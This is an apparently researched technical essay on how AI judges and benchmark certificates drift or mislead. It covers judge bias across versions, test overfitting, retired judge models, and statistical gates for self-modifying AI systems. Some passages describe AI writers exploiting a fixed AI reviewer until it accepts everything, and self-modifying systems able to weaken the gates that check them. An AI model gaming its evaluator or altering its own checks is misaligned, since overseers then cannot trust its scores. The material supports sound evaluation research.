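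The bets also detect only a change in the average score. On the correctness criterion, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 30% of assistant responses differently from its predecessor, but the average moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steady anchor averages therefore do not show that the evaluator gap is small. A team could instead test the absolute difference between the new scores and the original judge's stored scores, allowing for the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

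### A fixed judge can favour one version

Using the same judge can still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a new version of a product is better, because the judge's error rates may depend on which version produced the output.

Let $p_o$ and $p_n$ be the true success rates of the old and new versions. The judge passes a share $\mathrm{TPR}_o$ of the old version's successes and a share $\mathrm{FPR}_o$ of its failures. The difference $J=\mathrm{TPR}_o-\mathrm{FPR}_o$, called the Youden index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to success. The judge's pass rate for the old version is

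$$q_o=\mathrm{TPR}_o\,p_o+\mathrm{FPR}_o(1-p_o)=\mathrm{FPR}_o+J\,p_o.$$

For the new version, suppose the two rates change by $\Delta\mathrm{TPR}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{FPR}$. The pass rate is then

$$q_n=\mathrm{FPR}_o+J\,p_n+\delta,\qquad \delta=\Delta\mathrm{TPR}\;p_n+\Delta\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p_n).$$

Write $D_H=p_n-p_o$ for the true gain and $D_J=q_n-q_o$ for the gain according to the judge. Subtracting gives

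$$D_J=\delta+J\,D_H.$$

The judge therefore shrinks the true gain by the factor $J$ and adds $\delta$, the differential error. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, $\delta$ is zero and the measured gain has the correct sign when $J$ is positive. For two versions of similar quality, $J\,D_H$ is small and $\delta$ can easily outweigh it.

Suppose the success rate rises from 58% to 60%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's successes and 30% of its failures, so $J=0.6$. It passes only 85% of the new version's successes, perhaps because they are written in an unfamiliar style, and still passes 30% of its failures. Then $\delta=-0.05\times0.6$, or −3 points, and

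$$D_J=-3+0.6\times2=-1.8.$$

The judge reports a loss of 1.8 points when there was a gain of 2.

A common correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimate, uses known error rates to recover the true success rate from the judge's pass rate. If the team has labels only for the old version, it would calculate

$$\hat p_n=\frac{q_n-\mathrm{FPR}_o}{J}=p_n+\frac{\delta}{J}.$$

In the example, the new version's pass rate is 63%, so the estimate is $(0.63-0.30)/0.6=55\%$, 3 points below the old version's 58%. The correction removes the shrinkage but divides the differential error by 0.6, which enlarges it from −3 points to −5.

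Anchors cannot detect this error, because people collected and labelled them before the new version existed. The same judge scoring the same anchors gives the same average gap, so the bets gain nothing on average, however inaccurately the judge scores the new version's outputs. More anchors of the same kind would not help, so the team needs labels on the new version's own outputs.

### How large is the error for real coding agents?

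Jiapeng Li measured differential error on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using patches from 35 publicly released configurations of a coding agent called mini-SWE-agent. The plan named 20 pairs of successive versions before the judges saw any of the patches in the main study. Each judge received the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and had to decide whether the patch resolved the issue. The software's own tests provided the reference answer. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end, so the main analysis uses three:

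| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Version pairs with detectable differential error | Average error in the gain | Error after old-version calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 12 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 11 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

Differential error was detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, compared with about 1% of combinations for simulated judges that had the same error rates for every agent on a given task. On the same issues, the judges' acceptance rate for failed patches was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

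Calibrating with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Before calibration, differential error favoured the newer version by 6.8 points on average, but shrinkage partly offset this by reducing its apparent gain by about 4 points. Calibration removed the shrinkage but multiplied the remaining error by roughly three to five, because it divides by the judges' Youden indices, which had medians of only 0.19 to 0.38.

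Some of the increase is noise, because the correction also magnifies sampling error. It multiplied the error of the simulated judges by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real ones. The increase also depends on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 did assess, calibration raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

These errors had milder effects on release decisions. The judges and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge found a clear improvement where the test results were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests detected. No judge confidently declared a better version worse. So the main danger on these issues is overconfidence. After one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while GPT-6 Sol reported a gain of 9.6. The simulated judges disagreed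 with the tests more often, in about 33% of comparisons, because shrinkage hides real gains.

A confident reversal did occur with the customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark's automatic check of the final database, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The written policy forbade agents to call a tool and message the customer in the same turn, which Claude did in every conversation and GPT-4o did much less often. The database check did not test for this, but the judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The judge may have been right about the policy. If so, the team would need to decide which standard it wants before correcting the judge.

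Jiapeng Li also tested whether an agent's confident closing message misleads the judge. None of the three judges accepted measurably more failed patches when the message was added to the patch. In a later check with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, judges again accepted more failures from stronger agents. The check used the same 250 issues, so it does not show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

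The software tests are an imperfect reference, as METR's comparison with maintainers showed. A separate AI reviewer disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted, so some apparent judging errors may be faults in the tests. Adjusting for these disputes barely changed the link between an agent's strength and false acceptance, but no human reviewers checked the patches. The judges saw no test results and could not run the code, and judges with that access might do better. The verdicts and analysis code are not public, which limits independent checking. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, helped design the study, analyse the data and write the paper.

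The proposed remedy is a paired audit, in which the team gets reference results for both versions on a random sample of tasks. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can then narrow the estimate slightly. With 80 audited tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was on average 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it. The two versions usually succeed or fail on the same tasks, so only the minority of tasks where their results differ help determine which is better, and the judges were worse at telling success from failure on those tasks.

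### Fitting a frozen test

If both the judge and the test cases stay fixed, developers learn something about the test cases from every score. In the million-model example at the start, the developer listed the models before seeing any results. In practice, each new model usually depends on the scores of earlier ones.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and a developer submits 1,000 sets of answers produced by tossing coins. Each set scores close to 50%. The developer flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all the sets on each case. The vote scores about 60% on the test but would still be right only half the time on new cases. Correcting for 1,000 sets of answers fixed in advance gives a margin of 2.2 points. That margin doesn't cover the majority vote, because the developer used the test scores to construct the vote.

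A wider margin does cover it. The vote depends on the test only through 1,000 facts, namely whether each set scored above or below 50%, so it must be one of at most $2^{1000}$ possible models. Applying the earlier correction to a list of that length gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000\ln 2+\ln 20}{20{,}000}}\approx0.187,$$

or 18.7 points. The fewer facts about the test that went into a model, the smaller the margin it needs.

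The theory of such reuse, called adaptive data analysis, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and its companion, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The theory's main tool is differential privacy, which limits how much any single case can affect the probabilities of the published answers. A developer can then learn general patterns from the answers but very little about individual test cases, which limits overfitting to the test set.

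The 2015 paper turns this into a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. When a developer asks for a model's average loss, the algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the hidden test data, adding noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden average with random noise added and uses one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new test data.

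The worst-case guarantees can be loose. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives an error bound for Thresholdout that is at least the threshold divided by the square root of the permitted failure probability. With a threshold of 1 point, the bound at 95% confidence is therefore at least 4.5 points, before counting the noise.

A frozen test becomes unreliable after fewer submissions when its leaderboard reports several criteria, though users may want that extra feedback so they can choose their own weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies a leaderboard that must track the best score so far under every possible weighting of its criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm,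 the test size must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 submissions to a million then requires ten times as many test cases instead of 1.5 times as many.

Real benchmarks have held up better than the worst cases suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers built new test sets to match old ones. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over, so fitting the old test cases was probably not the main cause of the drop. One likely reason, noted in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make very similar predictions, so they have less scope to exploit chance features of its test set. These findings are reassuring about ordinary research, but they are weaker evidence about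 a developer or automated search that deliberately tries to exploit the test.

Scoring fresh cases with the same judge prevents developers from fitting particular cases, but they can still learn what the judge overrates, as happens when reward models are over-optimised.

### Failures outside the test

A fixed test also gives developers no reward for work on problems it leaves out. Suppose users need ten kinds of task equally often and a public benchmark covers four of them. A developer with a limited budget gets the highest score by spending all of it on those four. This would be true even if the test cases were secret and the scores perfectly accurate.

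*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer then chooses a model, and society cares about performance on all tasks, including some the evaluator doesn't know about. The paper proves that for any fixed, published set of tasks that leaves some out, there are situations in which the developer's best response is not the best model for society.

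Choosing tasks at random and keeping them private can help. The developer then prepares for whatever it thinks the evaluator might test. If it knows about all ten kinds of task and thinks each is equally likely to appear, it will spread its effort across all ten, even if the evaluator has only four. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

$$4B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi),$$

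where $\mu$ gives the real importance of each task, $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test, and $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The total variation distance measures how far the belief is from the real importance. This protection depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows, and tasks that neither of them has thought of remain uncovered.

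Repeated testing corrects the developer's beliefs. If the evaluator reveals $k$ of the $N$ tasks in each round, the bound on the loss after $t$ rounds is $4B\,kt/(kt+N)$. With 400 tasks and 8 revealed each round, the bound exceeds $B$ from the 17th round onwards. It is then no longer informative, since no loss can be larger than $B$. Revealing fewer tasks per round delays this but makes each score noisier.

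In the model, the evaluator can restore the incentive by looking for missing tasks, for instance through users' complaints, and adding them to the test. Truong and colleagues simulated this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning. The loss to society kept growing without these corrections, but with them it rose at first and then declined. The simulation assumes that the evaluator can tell which tasks are missing and how much they matter, which is probably the hardest part in practice. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit.

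A strictly frozen test cannot cover new kinds of failure, because adding tasks for them would change the evaluation. An organisation can score the original tasks separately to compare results over time, but it then needs a way to add new tasks without weakening the guarantee.

### When the provider withdraws the judge

A team may not be able to keep a hosted judge, because the provider can retire the model. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report 22 model retirements by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16.4 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. These retirements are a sample, so they do not give a typical lifetime for all models. By comparison, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but it does not require them to keep the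 model available.

A model can also remain available on one service after another has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own service in February 2026, while Google Cloud scheduled a later shutdown. A record of a frozen judge therefore needs to include the service that ran it.

A provider's recommended replacement can behave very differently from the model it replaces. Groq, a company that hosts models, recommended GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Siddiqui had already run both models on the same 50 cases, each requiring a decision to approve or decline. Ku and Siddiqui found that the replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions (38%), 18 of them from approve to decline. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because repeating the same request changed the decision in only about 2% of combinations of model and case.

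With only 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from 26% to 52%. The two models ran with different reply-length limits and reasoning settings, and the researchers made this comparison after the data existed. Another recommended replacement reversed 64% of decisions, but the old model in that comparison had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have reversed many of them.

If the evaluator gap were 38 points, the additive bound for the model certified at a risk of at most 9.2% would rise to 47.2%. Rescoring stored outputs would avoid the extra term, but it could not show what the old judge would have decided about new outputs. A team may need to know this to investigate a disputed decision or continue an old series of scores.

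If a model's developer has published its weights, as with both models in Groq's recommended switch, a team can run its own copy after a hosted service retires the model, and can keep the software and settings fixed too. A team whose judge is available only through a provider will eventually have to replace it, and can have the old and new judges score the same outputs only while both are still running.

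## How can a new evaluator be admitted without losing the guarantee?

A team that has to replace its evaluator needs a rule for choosing a new one. Most of the relevant research deals with a simpler problem, in which an AI system proposes changes to itself and a statistical gate accepts or rejects them. The best-understood gates let the system change almost anything except the evaluator. Proposals for replacing evaluators use much of the same statistics.

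### Gates that keep the evaluator fixed

The Two-Gate rule of Wang and colleagues accepts a new model only if it passes two checks. One is a large enough fall in measured risk on a validation sample:

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau).$$

The margin $\varepsilon_V$ covers, with high probability, the sampling error of every model that the system could adopt. The constant $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. Replacing each true risk by its measurement costs at most $\varepsilon_V$, so

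$$R(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})+\varepsilon_V\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-\varepsilon_V-\tau\le R(h_{\text{old}})-\tau.$$

Every accepted change therefore lowers the true risk by at least $\tau$.

The other check caps capacity, which keeps $\varepsilon_V$ small. Every model the system might adopt must belong to one family with a limited VC dimension, and the designers must choose that family before anyone looks at the validation sample. Limiting each new class separately would not be enough, because a system that moves through enough classes will eventually find a model that fits the sample by chance, even if each class contains only one model and so has a VC dimension of zero.

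Since the margin covers the whole family, the system can reuse one validation sample for any number of proposals. But the margin is large. In the earlier example of a million models and 10,000 cases, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 3 points, so if $\tau$ is half a point, the measured risk has to fall by 6.4 points. A model that starts at 8% could pass the gate only once, because a second fall of that size would take its measured risk below zero.

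Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, test each change separately on fresh data. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and give the whole sequence of tests a total error budget $\delta$. The $k$-th test might have an error rate of

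$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

and these rates add up to $\delta$. With a budget of 5%, the first test has an error rate of 2.5% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is then at most 5%, even if the system learns from earlier results which changes to propose.

The budget matters because small errors add up quickly. In one of their simulations, a system adopted changes after checking them on eight sampled tasks. Over 40 rounds, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. The budget also means that later tests need more data. To have a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by 2 points, a Hoeffding test needs about 59,000 fresh cases if it is the first test and about 92,000 if it is the tenth, though sharper tests can need fewer. The guarantee doesn't ensure progress, because a gate can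 avoid every error by rejecting every change.

Neither method covers a change of evaluator. Wang and colleagues keep the loss and the data distribution fixed. Wu and colleagues assume one scoring rule and one distribution of test cases when they claim that accepted changes are improvements. They put the evaluator, the test data, the testing code and the record of the error budget in a layer that the system cannot modify. In the current version of the paper, they state that a certificate issued under the old scoring rule does not authorise a change to that rule. This follows because the test measures the difference between two models under one scoring rule.

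### One evaluator per epoch

A system that never changes its evaluator can run out of useful feedback. In an experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an AI system learned to write scientific papers that an AI reviewer judged. When the reviewer stayed fixed, by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Half of the human-written papers used to test reviewers had been rejected.

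The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the reviewer change, but only at set times. It searches over many versions of a shared code base, each containing both the agents that do the work and the AI evaluators that judge it. Another agent edits the code to make new versions. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges every version's work until the epoch ends.
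2. During the epoch, the system edits promising versions and tests the results. This also produces new evaluators, but they don't yet affect anyone's score.
3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the new evaluators with the current one on an anchor set, whose labels come from people or from software tests.
4. The evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
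5. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the rankings.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its results so far. An evaluator that got 9 of 10 anchors right has an estimate of 0.64, and one that got 80 of 100 right has an estimate of 0.73, so a challenger with a short lucky streak does not replace an incumbent with a long record.

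The old scores have to be erased because they measure something different from the new ones. Suppose the old reviewer passed 90 of 100 pieces of work by version A. A stricter new reviewer would pass 40% of A's work and 60% of version B's. If A kept its 90 old passes, it would still look better than B until the new reviewer had judged more than 150 further pieces of A's work. Until then, the search would concentrate on the wrong version. Rescaling the old scores would not solve this, since the new reviewer may be stricter about some kinds of work than others.

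When the system replaces a reviewer, it keeps the results of software tests, which never involved the reviewer. It also keeps the work itself, so the new reviewer can score old work when the search returns to it. The system considers replacements after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if it rescored every old result each time, the total number of rescorings would be at most twice the number of evaluations in the whole search.

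Iacob and colleagues also ran the paper-writing search without erasure. The rankings barely moved when the reviewer changed (the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above), and replacements eventually stopped as old evidence accumulated. This supports the claim that old scores keep the rankings from changing. The final reviewer's anchor accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 95.0% with erasure, but the uncertainty on each figure was about 10 points, so the experiment does not show that erasure produces a more accurate reviewer.

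### How much a replacement can lose

Let $Q(e)$ be the accuracy of evaluator $e$ on the whole anchor set. If the system scores every candidate on every anchor, each replacement raises $Q$, because the current evaluator is one of the candidates and wins ties. With $N$ equally weighted anchors, each replacement raises accuracy by at least $1/N$, so there can be at most $N$ replacements.

Usually the system has only an estimate $b(e)$ of each accuracy. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true value and the new evaluator has the highest estimate, then

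$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;b(e_{\text{new}})-\eta\;\ge\;b(e_{\text{old}})-\eta\;\ge\;Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta.$$

The first and last inequalities each allow for one estimation error, and the middle one holds because the new evaluator won the comparison. A replacement can therefore lower the anchor accuracy by at most $2\eta$.

These losses can accumulate. Suppose $\eta$ is 2 points, the current evaluator's accuracy is 80% and a challenger's is 77%. If the estimates happen to be 78% and 79%, the challenger wins. At the next checkpoint, new estimates might put this evaluator at 75% and a challenger with a true accuracy of 74% at 76%, so accuracy falls again. After $T$ replacements the guarantee is only

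$$Q(e_T)\;\ge\;Q(e_0)-2\eta T.$$

In one experiment, the system replaced its code reviewer 11 times. With $\eta$ at 2 points, the bound would allow a total loss of 44 points.

The loss accumulates only if the estimates change between checkpoints. If each evaluator kept one fixed estimate, the winning estimates could only rise, and the total loss could never exceed $2\eta$. A system that collects new results can get the same bound by also requiring each winner to score at least as well as the original evaluator at the same checkpoint.

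Medical regulators face a version of this problem when developers keep updating a prediction model. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which each update has to be "not much worse" than the version before. A series of such approvals can slowly lower the model's quality, an effect known as bio-creep.

One could avoid the allowance by adapting Wu and colleagues' test for changes to models and training procedures. The adapted test would apply to changes of evaluator, with accuracy on the anchor set as the fixed measure of utility. With a budget of 5%, the chance that at least one replacement in the whole sequence fails to improve anchor accuracy is at most 5%. The anchor set and the testing code would have to stay in the protected layer.

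All these bounds concern accuracy on the anchors. If the anchors are a sample from a larger population of work, selecting among many evaluators adds another error. The code reviewer's anchor set had 114 patches, and the search produced 82 versions of the code. Even with independent patches and a list of 82 versions fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's margin for all the versions together would be about 19 points. But the patches came in pairs from 57 tasks, and anchor results helped decide which versions the search developed further, so the true margin should be wider.

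### Whether the evolving evaluators helped

Iacob and colleagues ran their main coding experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. They compared their Red Queen search with a similar search that had no evolving reviewer. The best coder from the Red Queen search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best from the other search solved 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the Red Queen score is wide, from about 63% to 94%. Each search had only one run, and the Red Queen search used 587 million tokens to find its best coder, while the other used 429 million. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

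Better reviewing also seems unlikely to explain the DeepSWE result. The search found its best coder after three of the 11 replacements. Until the last reviewer took over, the reviewers accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the software tests, so they gave the search almost no useful information. The gate had chosen each of them for doing better on the anchors than its rivals, but it had no minimum standard, so it could admit a bad reviewer if the others were worse.

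The last reviewer was more accurate than an earlier one on the 337 patches that both judged. It accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewer, but it also accepted fewer of the passing patches, 47% instead of 89%. Weighting passing and failing patches equally, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewer. The gate eventually admitted an evaluator that worked on the search's own output, but too late to influence the best coder.

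Scores can be compared across epochs for the coder, which has software tests, and for the reviewers and proof graders, which have human or test-based labels. The paper writer and the proof writer have neither, so their scores come entirely from the current evaluator. This makes their results harder to compare, because a change in score between epochs could come from the writer or from the evaluator.

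For this reason, Iacob and colleagues used fixed panels of AI judges to compare writers after the search. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers from the best Red Queen writer, compared with 21.8% of those from the search with a fixed reviewer. Individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the Red Queen papers ranged from 5% to 86%. No human experts assessed these papers.

On mathematical proofs, the Red Queen system averaged 4.33 out of 7, and an existing human-designed system averaged 4.07. But one of the three graders had developed alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the apparent lead came from the system's own evaluator.

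### What a certificate records

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, SEA, which keeps the underlying language model frozen and changes the instructions, tools and other software around it. In every round, SEA issues a certificate that records whether it accepted a change, how much of the error budget it spent and what it measured, so an auditor can later reconstruct the sequence of decisions.

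The gate for software changes builds on the work of Wu and colleagues. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement, and subtracts a correction for the possibility that the change will alter the tasks or data the system receives. The gate accepts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance. Like the $2\eta$ allowance, this tolerance lets small losses accumulate.

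The theorems behind the certificates assume that the data and the evaluator do not depend on the system being tested, but a self-modifying system can influence both. Sengupta points out that breaking a theorem's assumptions does not make its conclusion false, so the stated error rate might still hold or be only slightly wrong. Sengupta calls it an "open conjecture" whether the classical guarantees hold in this closed loop. A certificate therefore shows that the system ran a particular test and got a particular result, but it establishes the stated error rate only if someone can justify the test's assumptions for that system.

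Sengupta left the gate for software changes out of SEA's live coding runs because it took too long, so the coding results do not show how well the gate works. On 52 issues from SWE-bench Verified, SEA's other methods, such as searching over small edits and checking them, raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs, so nobody knows how much the numbers would vary if Sengupta repeated them.

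SEA admits some new evaluators during these runs. The language model writes its own tests from the description of a software fault, and the system accepts a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. This rule removes tests that would pass any code, but it can still admit a test that fails because of a mistake in the test itself. Sengupta therefore keeps the benchmark's own tests separate and uses them only for the final score.

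Another part of SEA limits how far a learned preference model can move from a fixed anchor. The anchor should contain real human preferences, but the coding runs had none, so the software used a neutral default that treated every option as equally good. This gate could then keep the preference model close to neutral, but it did not protect human preferences. Its certificate looks the same whether or not the anchor is meaningful, so the certificate needs to record what the anchor contains.

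### Who judges the new standard?

One objection applies to all of these gates. Deciding whether a new evaluator is better requires a standard, and if that standard can change too, judging the change requires another standard, and so on without end. Wang and colleagues raise this problem for their own gate, since a system that can modify the gate may weaken it. They suggest making the gate impossible to change, having an outside party enforce it, or putting another gate in front of it. With the last option, the new gate would need the same protection, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

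A reasonable reply is that a guarantee doesn't need an ultimate standard. It can be relative to something that stays fixed, such as a set of anchors with trusted labels. This reply can be made precise for pass/fail evaluators. Write $R_*(h)$ for the risk according to the trusted labels. If the anchors are representative of the model's outputs, an evaluator with anchor accuracy $Q(e)$ disagrees with the trusted labels on a share $1-Q(e)$ of outputs. That share is an evaluator gap, so

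$$R_*(h)\;\le\;R_e(h)+1-Q(e).$$

If the current evaluator is 95% accurate and gives the model a risk of 8%, its risk under the trusted labels is at most 13%. The number of earlier evaluators does not affect this limit, because the bound compares the current evaluator directly with the anchors.

The anchors do much less to preserve a certificate issued under the original evaluator. Two evaluators that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of outputs if they make their mistakes on different outputs. A model whose risk is certified at 9.2% under the old evaluator could then have a risk of up to 49.2% under the new one. An organisation therefore has to decide whether to preserve agreement with the trusted labels or with the old evaluator, since a gate that checks one may not protect the other.

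### Incomplete anchors

The reply to the regress also depends on the anchors being representative. Suppose they cover only nine-tenths of a model's outputs. The old evaluator is right on 95% of the covered outputs and 90% of the rest, or 94.5% overall. A new evaluator is right on 97% of the covered outputs but only 20% of the rest, or 89.3% overall. The gate would admit the new evaluator because it does better on the covered outputs, even though it is worse overall.

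Something like this may have happened with the AI paper reviewers. Their anchors were human-written papers with known conference decisions. A reviewer from the search with a fixed evaluator judged 88% of the held-out papers correctly, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards machine-written text. The anchors could not reveal such a bias because none of them were machine-written.

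To fix this, the designers collected the AI papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted 32% of the held-out human papers and 29% to 31% of the AI papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for a reviewer from before the change. But nobody checked whether the AI papers in the collection deserved rejection. The reviewer became harsher on them because the designers rewarded it for rejecting them, so the similar acceptance rates are weak evidence that its decisions are correct.

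The changing collection also weakens the guarantee. It makes up a quarter of the reviewer's score, so changing its contents can move that score by up to 25 points. Comparisons between scores from different epochs must allow for this shift in addition to $2\eta$.

Ariq and Shahid (October 2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, derive an explicit penalty for incomplete anchors. Their gate compares the old and new versions of a model on anchors not used in training. It needs no labels because it only measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. If the largest KL divergence on any anchor exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, the gate tries blends of the old and new parameters and keeps the largest step that passes.

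Suppose every input that matters lies within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, and the divergence between the two versions changes by at most $L$ times the distance between inputs. The divergence on any of these inputs is then at most

$$\epsilon+L\rho.$$

The gate checks the first term directly. The second term allows for everything between the anchors, and it can be large if the anchors are sparse or the model's behaviour changes sharply.

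Covering rare cases takes many anchors. If the inputs fall into 1,000 small regions, each with a probability of at least 0.1%, the theorem requires about 9,900 random anchors to cover them all with 95% confidence. Hazards rarer than that need deliberately chosen anchors. Ariq and Shahid's experiment tested the check on the anchors but not the wider guarantee, because they did not estimate $L$ or $\rho$.

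In this small experiment, a simple model learned to recognise six human activities, such as walking, from smartphone sensor data that arrived from five groups of people in turn. "Forgetting" is the average drop from the model's best accuracy on each group to its final accuracy on that group.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted updates | 93.04% | 1.01 points |
| Updates that also replay old labelled data | 93.17% | 0.85 points |
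| Updates through the gate | 88.48% | 0.00 points |
| No updates after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 points |

The gate removed about one point of forgetting but lost more than half of the accuracy gain that unrestricted updates achieved over no updates. Replaying old data gave the best accuracy, but it allowed some forgetting and needed labels.

An organisation could adapt this gate to an AI judge that reports probabilities for its verdicts. By Pinsker's inequality, the experiment's limit of 0.05 nats allows the probability of a "fail" verdict to change by up to 15.8 percentage points on each anchor. If the same limit held for every output, the certified ceiling of 9.2% would rise to 25% after one update. The allowed changes also add up over successive updates, so Ariq and Shahid recommend comparing each new version with a stable reference as well as with its immediate predecessor.

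### Outdated anchors

Stability becomes a problem when the anchor labels are wrong. Suppose the lender that replaced its 90-day rule with a 30-day one still has 1,000 anchor loans labelled under the old rule, and the new rule would change 40 of those labels. An evaluator that applies the new rule perfectly would be 96% accurate on these anchors, while one that applies the old rule perfectly would be 100% accurate. A gate based on these anchors would therefore reject the correct evaluator. Adding more loans labelled under the old rule would only increase the statistical confidence in that wrong decision.

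A gate that requires similar behaviour has the same weakness. It would reject the new evaluator once one of the 40 loans was used as an anchor, because a complete reversal on a single anchor exceeds any reasonable limit. Ariq and Shahid recognise that their gate could block necessary corrections to harmful behaviour and call for explicit exceptions with human approval.

The lender can relabel the 40 loans and score both evaluators again. But relabelling is itself a change of evaluator, and the lender cannot use the gate to approve it because the gate depends on those labels, so the regress objection applies to the anchors.

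Splitting the anchors limits how much has to be decided outside the gate. The other 960 loans have the same correct label under both rules, so the lender can keep them fixed and require the new evaluator to do at least as well as the old one on them. This would catch accidental damage, such as a programming error that misreads payment dates. For the 40 disputed loans, the lender can measure how often the evaluators disagree and which rule each one follows, but those statistics can't establish that 30 days is a better definition of a bad loan than 90. A person or institution with authority over the definition has to approve that part of the change.

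## How are changes to measures governed in practice?

An organisation can make a change of evaluator easy for others to check by following five steps:

1. Write down the new rule and the reason for it before anyone sees its effect on the scores.
2. Score the same stored outputs with both evaluators.
3. Publish both sets of results.
4. Have someone other than the party being measured approve the change.
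5. Keep the old evaluator in working order, so that going back is possible.

The first step matters because people can justify almost any change once they know they like the result. The fourth addresses the problem of someone deliberately choosing a lenient rule, which no statistical margin corrects. In April 2012, JPMorgan published only the figure from its new value-at-risk model, although it still had the old model and returned to it in May.

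*SFA-Bench White Paper v1.0* (Neal, 2026) proposes similar steps for self-improving AI systems, including registering the test beforehand and having a person ratify the result. The paper is a community contribution to a European Commission website, not a Commission position.

Steps 2 and 3 produce a table with four entries. Here is an invented case in which the new evaluator is stricter:

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
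|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| New model | 7.0% | 9.0% |

A developer who published only the old model's score under the old evaluator and the new model's score under the new one would report a rise in risk from 8% to 9%. The full table shows that the new model's risk is lower by 1 point under the old evaluator and by 1.5 points under the new one. The reported risk rises because the stricter evaluator adds 2 points to the new model's risk, which outweighs the 1-point improvement. In the earlier example, a lenient evaluator hid a decline in performance in the same way. If all four figures come from the same 10,000 cases, and the two models' verdicts differ on 5% of them under the old evaluator, the 95% interval for the 1-point gain is about 0.6 to 1.4 points.

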